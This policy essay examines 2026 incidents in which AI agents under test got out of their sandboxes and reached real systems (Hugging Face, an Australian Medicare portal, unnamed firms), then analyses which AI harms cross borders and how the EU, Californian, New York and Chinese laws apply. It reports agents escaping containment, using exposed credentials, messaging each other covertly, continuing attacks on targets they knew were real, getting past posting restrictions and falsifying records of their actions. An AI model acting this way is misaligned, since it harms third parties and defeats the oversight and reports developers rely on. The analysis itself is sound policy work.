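OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack that began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs were leaving one another messages on 12 May. On 13 and 26 May, other agents in training used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, although OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May led to the attack. An OpenAI team noticed some of this behaviour in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on duty advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July,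 repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

In their model of racing firms, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it externally. OpenAI had no plans to deploy the main AI model in this attack.

### Tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it had misunderstood the set-up at Irregular, the company that ran these tests, and the connection was open. In one run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic did not name the organisations. The two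 it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend. This is largely convincing, because a model told to attack a simulated company will attack a real one if it cannot tell them apart. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. The newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns against drawing much from so few cases.

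OpenAI had a very similar accident with Irregular. In a blog post quoting OpenAI's explanation, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the fictional target of a test had the same name as a real website, which the model then attacked. One of Anthropic's incidents began in the same way. A contractor that works for several developers can therefore expose all of them to the same mistake, so their risks are not fully independent.

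The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its tests to the internet. OpenAI explains that AISI wanted the agents to find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and that it had turned off the filters against hacking. Willison calls the result an attack too. The incident therefore began in Britain, because its government was trying to learn how dangerous an American model was. A country that trains no frontier models can still add to the total risk by testing them.

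Google had a similar case, but less information is available about it. According to a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the clearest example of harm that crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from a government statistics agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public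 data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there read the email the next day and confirmed the security hole on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and complained about the delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

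The Medicare breach happened during evaluation, although research on medical spending sounds like something a customer might ask for. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes an OpenAI statement that its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breaches had occurred while it was evaluating an unreleased model. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at the same hearing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes his opening statement, which attributes the access to Australian government websites to "internal training and evaluation". That wording leaves open that models in training reached some of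 the other sites.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The notice came faster than before, but the monitoring did not stop the agent from getting in.

### Would an import rule have helped?

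The table covers these cases and one at a German website. All the developers are American. In the last column, "import rule" means a rule in the affected country that bars foreign AI products or sets conditions on how they behave when people there use them.

| Incident | Stage | Who was affected | Had the country imported the model? | Who disclosed it, and how late | Would an import rule have prevented it? |
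|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, use of Hugging Face accounts, May | Training | Hugging Face (US) and account holders | Domestic case | OpenAI, after three months | No |
| OpenAI, Medicare, June | Evaluation | Australian government | ChatGPT, but not this model | OpenAI told the agency after 84 days | No |
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face, July | Evaluation | Hugging Face (US) | Domestic case | Hugging Face after 5 days, OpenAI after 10 | No |
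| Anthropic, from April | Evaluation | Three unnamed organisations | Unknown | Anthropic, after up to four months | No |
| Google, May | Evaluation | Three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| OpenAI, tests by Irregular | Evaluation | Owner of a website | Unknown | OpenAI in August, delay unknown | No |
| OpenAI, tests by AISI | Evaluation by the British government | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI and AISI in August, delay unknown | No |
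| OpenAI, wiki site, early 2026 | Unclear, probably training or evaluation | German site | Unknown | OpenAI, after a press report | Probably not |
| OpenAI, New South Wales, September | Training or evaluation | State government | ChatGPT, but probably not this model | OpenAI, within 48 hours | Probably not |

Australia had no dedicated AI law in June, and its government plans to pass one in 2027. Even if Australia had already had the strictest product rule in the world and had refused to admit ChatGPT, OpenAI could still have run its test, and the agent could still have reached the Medicare portal over the public internet. Refusing ChatGPT would also have been drastic, since around half of Australian adults use it, according to Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust*. Australia might have done better to make prompt notice of incidents a condition of selling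 ChatGPT. That could have saved most of the 84 days, though it would not have kept the agent out.

The same reasoning applies to the organisations whose countries are unknown, because in each case the danger came from a test and reached them over the internet. Some of the models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were also products, but a rule for the version on sale would not have affected the version the developer was testing with its filters switched off.

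A strict product rule might cause more incidents of this kind. Before admitting a model, a regulator will probably want to know whether it can break into computers, and developers find this out with the sort of test that went wrong in July. If the regulator demands the results but sets no rules for how developers run the test, it creates more opportunities for an escape.

Import restrictions can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ban on foreign open-weight models would have removed that option.

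Better computer security would have protected some of the victims. The Medicare portal had a hole that its owners could have closed, and Anthropic's models got in by basic methods. An importing state can improve its own systems without anyone's permission, and it probably should. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, so ordinary good practice would not have been enough.

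### What the public record leaves out

The July attack prompted the reviews that uncovered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents. Until then, neither company knew about them, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that its models have stayed in their sandboxes. The table includes no Chinese developer, but this may only mean that none has looked or published what it found.

Even a developer that knows about an incident may not disclose it. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards only after Reuters reported that they had taken over a German one (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had a process for disclosing security incidents and treated the attack on Hugging Face as one, but it saw the wiki activity as another example of misaligned behaviour that it had already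 documented. OpenAI also said that the industry has no standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and evaluation.

Outside investigators also depended on OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a narrow range of dates to investigate, which excluded the training runs in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted there. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work.

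The table is also selective because it includes only harm from development and testing. Criminals and careless customers also did harm with released models in 2026, and the cases in the table do not show which source did more.

### From these incidents to a catastrophe

Developers have to let a new model attempt dangerous tasks to test it, so the danger exists inside the company before any customer or foreign regulator has seen the model. The incidents show that sandboxes fail at more than one company and for more than one reason, and that a model that gets out can reach organisations with no connection to its developer.

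A more capable model could do far more damage by the same route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. A model with similar access and greater ability might disable hospitals or power stations in any country, either to serve a goal it had acquired or as a side effect of pursuing a harmless one.

This step is a forecast, but there is some evidence for it. OpenAI described an internal model that kept looking for ways past its sandbox where earlier models had given up. IT Brief New Zealand reports that this model was told to share some results only on the company's internal chat, but got around the restrictions and posted them on a public site. The METR investigators found that agents working together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions.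 The falsifications were small, but larger ones would make it harder for a developer that relies on such records to spot trouble. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

A sceptic can reasonably answer that nobody died in any of these cases, and that stolen data is far from mass deaths. We could not work out how likely a catastrophic break-in is from a hundred small ones, because a catastrophe may need abilities or goals that no model has yet shown. Small accidents may even make a large one less likely, if developers learn from them. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the model responsible for most of it and delayed its largest training run.

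The sceptic can add that most of these models were following tests that asked them to hack something, and were running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's software and instructions. It also found that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. On this view, the remedy is to use safeguards that already exist.

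The Medicare case best answers the point about hacking tests, because that agent's task was to look up statistics. Kwon called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". That is probably fair, but an ordinary research task was enough to produce one. The number of runs also matters. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so if safeguards made such failures a hundred times rarer, ten million similar tests would still produce about four.

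Nobody can infer the probability of a catastrophe from these incidents, and this is the sceptic's strongest point. But a developer would be unwise to be reassured by it, because the incidents show that a route to catastrophe exists and that companies with strong reasons to close it had not done so. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and its new controls will not apply to them.

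The largest of these attacks hit an American company, which gives the American government its own reason to demand better containment, but it has less reason to take losses in Australia or Germany into account.

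## Expert assessments: which AI harms stay inside one country

The 2026 incidents affected organisations that had never bought the models involved. Many other AI harms happen only if someone in the affected country uses the product, and an import rule can deal with those. A government deciding where equivalence is safe therefore needs a way to tell harms that stay inside one country from harms that cross borders.

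The best-known expert classification sorts AI harms by how they come about, not by whether they cross borders. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malicious use covers both blackmail with fake images, which hurts one person, and help with biological weapons, which could start an epidemic. Malfunctions range from a chatbot's wrong answers to a loss of control over the model. The report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias and privacy. It makes no policy recommendations, so it offers no guidance on which risks governments can handle through import rules.

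### Four questions

A government can sort harms by asking four questions:

- Does refusing the product keep the harm out?
- Does the harm need users in the affected country?
- Can the affected state act in time?
- Can anyone reverse the harm?

The questions about refusal and local users determine whether a harm is contained. If people can suffer the harm only when a local person or company uses the product, the state can largely keep it out. The questions about time and reversal help to decide what to do about it. A contained harm that strikes suddenly and does permanent damage calls for checks before sale, whereas a recall may be enough for one that develops slowly. When a harm crosses borders, a state may be able to rely on its own defences if it has time to respond and the means to repair the damage. Otherwise, somebody has to prevent the harm where it begins.

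The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly ranks risks by urgency, which includes how fast they spread and how much time there is to intervene, and by the reach, duration and reversibility of their consequences. However, a harm can reach the whole world without spilling over from one country to another. If a hundred countries buy the same biased software, people in all of them suffer, but each country could have refused it.

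### Six harms

| Harm | Does refusal keep it out? | Does it need local users? | Can the affected state act in time? | Can anyone reverse it? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes | Yes, employers | Usually, once someone notices | Partly | Contained |
| Faulty medical device | Yes | Yes, patients or hospitals | A recall stops further injuries | Often not | Contained |
| Fraud by synthetic media | No | No | Often | Sometimes | Spilling, but partly manageable at home |
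| Hosted model misused from a third country | No | No | Only with the provider's help | Depends on the attack | Spilling |
| Open weights misused anywhere | No | No | Often not | Depends on the attack | Spilling |
| Loss of control over a developer's internal system | No | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Spilling |

A biased hiring tool can harm applicants who never touch the software, but only if an employer uses it, and the applicants' government can forbid that or require tests first. Similarly, a country that refuses a faulty insulin pump has hardly any patients wearing one. The pump may permanently injure its users, which is a reason to test it carefully before sale.

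Fraud is different because the criminal chooses the software. The World Internet Conference notes that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials. A criminal abroad could do the same to any country, whatever voice software that country has banned. Still, the victim has to believe the message, and local banks, telephone companies and police can do a good deal to protect people. Time can be short, though. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform removed it after people reported it, but removal would have helped much less if the video had appeared on the morning of the vote.

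If someone in country C uses a model running on servers in country A to attack hospitals in country B, a ban on the model in B does not affect the attacker. The provider can close the attacker's account, and A can order it to. B therefore depends on A's rules and on a quick way to reach the right people there. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found that only seven had fairly stable arrangements for sharing information about cross-border risks and holding joint exercises. Only six had such arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

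Closing an account does not stop an attacker who has downloaded open weights, and a system that has escaped its developer's control can cause harm without users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries there face less harm of the kind that stays within their borders for now, but low use does not protect them from an escaped model.

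### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent survey on the severity of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do between late 2025 and late 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

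Each expert rated only risks in his or her own field, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

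On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. The table shows the five they rated most severe overall. The last column applies the questions about refusal and local users, which the experts did not answer.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With new measures | Does it spill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% | Yes |
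| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | Partly |
| Races between developers | 16.6% | 7% | Yes |
| Unintentionally false information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Mostly not |

Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with new measures. Neither risk stays entirely inside one country. Carbon dioxide from a foreign data centre warms every country, and a country that bans AI from its offices may still lose jobs to foreign competitors that use it. A country that refuses a foreign company's products may also not stop that company from becoming very powerful elsewhere. So all five risks that remained above 10 percent cross borders at least in part. This does not show that they persisted because they cross borders. The experts were imagining measures by governments in general, and the risk from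 races, which certainly crosses borders, fell by more than half.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They gave the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert explained that members of the public lack the leverage to reduce the risks. A government with no developers in its country has similarly little leverage over harm that spills in from abroad. But the survey grouped all governance actors together, so its results do not show whether the experts held the developer's government or the victims' government responsible.

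### What the survey can establish

The survey shows that many people who work on AI risk, most of them outside the frontier companies, think catastrophe within five years is a serious possibility, and that they broadly agree on who should prevent it. It does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not trained forecasters, that worried people may be more likely to join such a panel, and that specialists in a risk may overrate it. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but some of the difference is due to their stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The survey would count a wave of fraud that cost $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The number of people behind each risk estimate also varied widely, from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack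 of transparency.

The survey did not ask experts whether a harm could reach a country that had refused the product. Parts of the severity scale suggest an answer. For infrastructure, the top level means a collapse across a continent or the world. But a million deaths could all occur in one country, and a worldwide total could be the sum of harms that each stayed inside one country. Saeri and colleagues write that weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and competitive races extend beyond any single country, and that most legislation stops at the border, but this is their interpretation, not a survey result.

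The panel also had few experts from countries that mostly import AI. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Experts from importing countries might have answered differently about which harms a government can keep out, since that depends partly on the strength of its regulators.

### Two kinds of obligation

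Equivalence suits harms that stay inside one country. If a foreign state's tests protect job applicants in Brazil as well as Brazil's own tests would, Brazil can accept them without asking how that state protects anyone else. If Brazil misjudges the tests, it can withdraw its acceptance, and the people harmed in the meantime are people it had the power to protect.

For harms that spill across borders, the state that hosts the developer would need to have obligations to all states, including those that buy nothing from it. For example, it could be required to make developers contain their models during tests, warn affected governments quickly, cut off customers who attack people abroad, and check for dangerous abilities before a developer publishes a model's weights.

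Another way to make developers care about people abroad is to make them pay for the harm they cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines this approach for harms whose effects, scale or causes cross borders. This category is wider than spilling harm and includes the case of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with a bribery scandal. A lawsuit is complicated because the company is American, but most of the harm depended on Australians using the chatbot.

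Tran points out that victims may struggle to prove fault, find a court with jurisdiction or collect compensation, especially in poorer countries. Some existing schemes avoid these problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made nuclear reactor operators liable without fault and required them to buy private insurance, with a government guarantee for larger losses. Tran doubts that governments should provide a similar guarantee to AI companies, because the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits.

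Compensation seems a good remedy for fraud or a break-in at a hospital, and the prospect of paying it would encourage care. It works poorly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and some victims would be dead. A developer that expects any disaster to bankrupt it also has little reason to care how large the disaster is.

### Harms that are hard to sort

A general-purpose model can cause harm both within one country and across borders. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. The local regulator can take the chatbot off the market, but it cannot withdraw the weights, which an attacker elsewhere might be using. Governments therefore have to classify harms instead of products, and a decision to grant equivalence should name the harms it covers. Otherwise, a company could present a certificate for accurate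 medical answers as general approval of the model.

Harms contained within one country can also build up until they affect others. The World Internet Conference cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models. Each country might reasonably admit the same model to its banks. If the model failed everywhere at once, a country whose banks had never used it could lose money on loans to the others. Before treating a harm as contained, a regulator should ask what would happen if most other countries admitted the product too.

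The classification can also change for other reasons, for example if thieves copy a model's weights. Governments would have to review their lists regularly, and a release of open weights would be an obvious time to do so.

If governments wrongly assume that an AI harm will stay inside one country, they may accept one another's product rules while nobody checks the developer's tests. If they wrongly assume it will cross borders, they delay useful products, waste negotiators' time and give protectionists an excuse to exclude foreign software.

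Suppose that treating a contained harm as one that spills across borders causes a loss of 1, that the opposite mistake causes a loss of K, and that the harm has probability p of spilling. A government should then treat the harm as spilling when pK is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is greater than 1/(K + 1). If K is 2, as it might be for a harm that is easy to repair, this threshold is one third. If K is 50, it is about 2 percent.

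A fair objection is that anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use this rule to put every product in the spilling group. Governments could guard against this by requiring whoever proposes to treat a harm as spilling to explain how it would reach a country that had refused the product. An escaped model could reach that country over the internet, but it is hard to think of a route for the harm from a biased hiring tool.

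### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The European Union has tried to separate the risks of the most capable models from ordinary product risks. Article 3(65) of its AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

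This definition sorts risks mainly by size. If thousands of European employers used hiring software built on the same biased model, the risk might well be systemic, even though the EU could avoid it by keeping the model off its market. The reference to the value chain also fits products better than internal systems, because a model that escapes during a test can do harm without passing through any other company.

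Under this definition, a regulator concerned only with Europe would still have good reason to consider a model's ability to design a pathogen, for instance, because a catastrophe that spread around the world would certainly affect the Union market. The regulator's precautions would protect people elsewhere too. But the definition would give it no reason to count that benefit, so it might demand less care than the worldwide danger justified. A risk that fell entirely on people outside Europe and left the Union market untouched would not seem to be systemic, even if a European company had created it.

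## Legal texts: what AI laws cover before a model is sold

A law can prevent something like the Medicare breach only if it binds the developer while the model is in training or testing. AI laws differ on whether they bind developers at that stage and on whether they protect anyone outside the state that passed them. The EU's AI Act is the hardest to classify because some of its articles exclude development and others regulate it.

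### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever those companies are based. An AI system is one or more models plus the software that lets people use them or lets them act. The Act applies to a system once the company puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

Three provisions limit this scope:

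- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system is on the market or in service.
- Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

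On these provisions alone, a developer in California could train and test a new model without thinking about EU law.

### Duties that begin during training

Article 55, however, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that stem from development. They must also evaluate their models, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The words "at Union level" repeat the limit in the definition of systemic risk, so the duty to assess and mitigate also leaves out dangers that threaten only people outside the EU.

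The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, presents Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, as the general rule. It explains that some duties nonetheless apply to models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". The Act therefore imposes some duties during development, but only for models intended for the EU market.

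Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on. Before that run, providers should estimate how much computation it will use, and if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

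Suppose a company plans a large model in January, trains it from February to June, uses it internally until December and then sells it in Europe. It has to notify the Commission in January and manage the risks from February, ten months before it has a European customer.

Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so the Code covers internal use too.

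The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider later develops from one pre-training run as the same model. This could matter for the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, testing the model with its filters switched off was part of its regulated lifecycle. Under the guidelines, the unreleased research model behind most of the attack would be covered if it came from the same pre-training run as a model sold in Europe, but probably not if OpenAI had trained it separately. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

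### The dispute over internal deployment

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) finds four ways the Act could cover internal deployment, although it never mentions the practice by name. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. He notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

Two of them depend on what counts as supplying a system. A developer that makes a system available to its own staff in Europe could be putting it into service there. It could also be placing the system on the market, because the Act's phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" need not mean a sale. Pistillo himself doubts that anyone would naturally describe internal use that way.

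The other two depend on where the staff are or where the results are used. Employees in Europe who use the system would count as "deployers" located in the Union. The Act also covers foreign companies when the output of their systems "is used in the Union", for example when colleagues in Paris use results from an internal research system in California.

All four require some connection with Europe. A developer with no European staff, whose internal results never reach Europe, would escape all of them.

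The main objection to reading the EU AI Act as covering internal deployment is that Article 2(1) mentions putting systems into service but covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal deployment involves such a system, since a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much work. The opposite reading would also oddly mean that the Act covers internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

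Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect anyone's rights. But the European Commission interprets this exemption as not covering models with systemic risk.

Another objection is that developers use their internal models mainly for research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. He bases the distinction on the EU's regulation on chemicals, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research means work on developing a product or improving its manufacture. In his view, a small model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study would be exempt, but a system that helps build the company's next commercial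 model would not. He admits that scale is a doubtful test, since work at the Large Hadron Collider is certainly scientific research despite its size.

Pistillo's argument seems good for developers with offices or customers in Europe. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

For catastrophic risk, though, Pistillo's concession about Article 2(8) matters more than the rest of his argument. He accepts that the article exempts research and testing before any deployment, internal or external, and leaves open whether it also exempts training. The 2026 incidents happened mostly in training and evaluation. So even if he is right about internal deployment, the Act would cover the stage before deployment only through the lifecycle rule, which applies to models that are on the European market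 or heading for it.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The European Commission used these powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published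 summaries of their training data.

The incidents seem to have been part of the reason for the requests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German news site Heise, connects the requests with models that broke out of their test environments, and quotes a Commission spokesman who thought it high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to its earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act. So both the Commission and OpenAI appear to have treated a failed test in America as a matter for European law.

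We can learn little from this about developers that stay out of Europe, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell there. The Commission's strongest measures also concern the European market. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would not stop the developer from training another. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That advice suits ordinary products such as food, but a dangerous model may do harm without ever being on the market.

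The fines reach further because they depend on worldwide turnover. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means evaluators working inside the companies. Such evaluators could see a model months before its release.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly regulates internal use. Pistillo contrasts it with the AI Act because it requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they do this and regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency office.

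These duties apply whether or not the model is sold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the victims need not be Californian. On paper, SB 53 therefore gives Australians more protection from a Californian laboratory than the EU's definition of systemic risk does.

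OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, and SB 53 was in force when their models got out. The law leaves each company to write its own framework, and the state can penalise a company that does not follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas a company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million in the EU. SB 53 mainly requires companies to report incidents that injure or kill someone, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it.

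The computing thresholds also leave out some strong models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold but below California's, and that Kimi K2.5, which is almost as capable, is below both. The Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as one with systemic risk, but only after someone notices the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and evaluation. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

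### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

As in the EU, a company that offers a service must meet requirements for how its model was trained, such as using data from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the authorities can have it blocked.

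These Measures therefore impose no obligations on a Chinese developer that keeps a very capable model to itself. China's general laws on cybersecurity and crime would still apply if the model attacked somebody, but they do not require the developer to assess the model beforehand. This gap matters to other countries because China is one of the two countries that could plausibly host frontier training. Its generative AI rules protect users in China from services, much as an import rule would, even when the developer is also in China.

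### Three cases

The table applies the laws to a model sold in the regulating state, a model used only inside a foreign developer, and open weights released abroad by a company with no local presence. It assumes the model and the company are large enough to meet each law's thresholds.

| Law | Sold in the regulating state | Used only inside a foreign developer | Open weights released abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
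| EU AI Act | Covered from the large pre-training run | Not covered, unless staff in the EU use it or its output reaches the EU | Covered if people in the EU can download it, but hard to enforce |
| California, SB 53 | Covered from the start of training | The text does not exclude it, but California could hardly enforce it | The same |
| New York, RAISE Act (as first passed) | Covered before release | Not covered, unless the model operates in New York | Arguably covered if it runs in New York, but hard to enforce |
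| China, 2023 Measures | Covered if offered to the public | Excluded | Not covered until someone offers a public service in China with it |

EU law covers open-weight models but can require little of their developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. A foreign company must then appoint a representative in the Union, unless the model has no systemic risk and the company publishes it under a genuinely open-source licence. Kimi K2.5 is below the systemic-risk threshold, so if its licence qualified, Moonshot would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

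A company can also exclude the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If someone else then builds a product on the model and sells it there, that person becomes the provider. This protects the product's buyers but does not address misuse of the model's weights from abroad.

Even when the Act applies in full, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and it could not recall the published weights.

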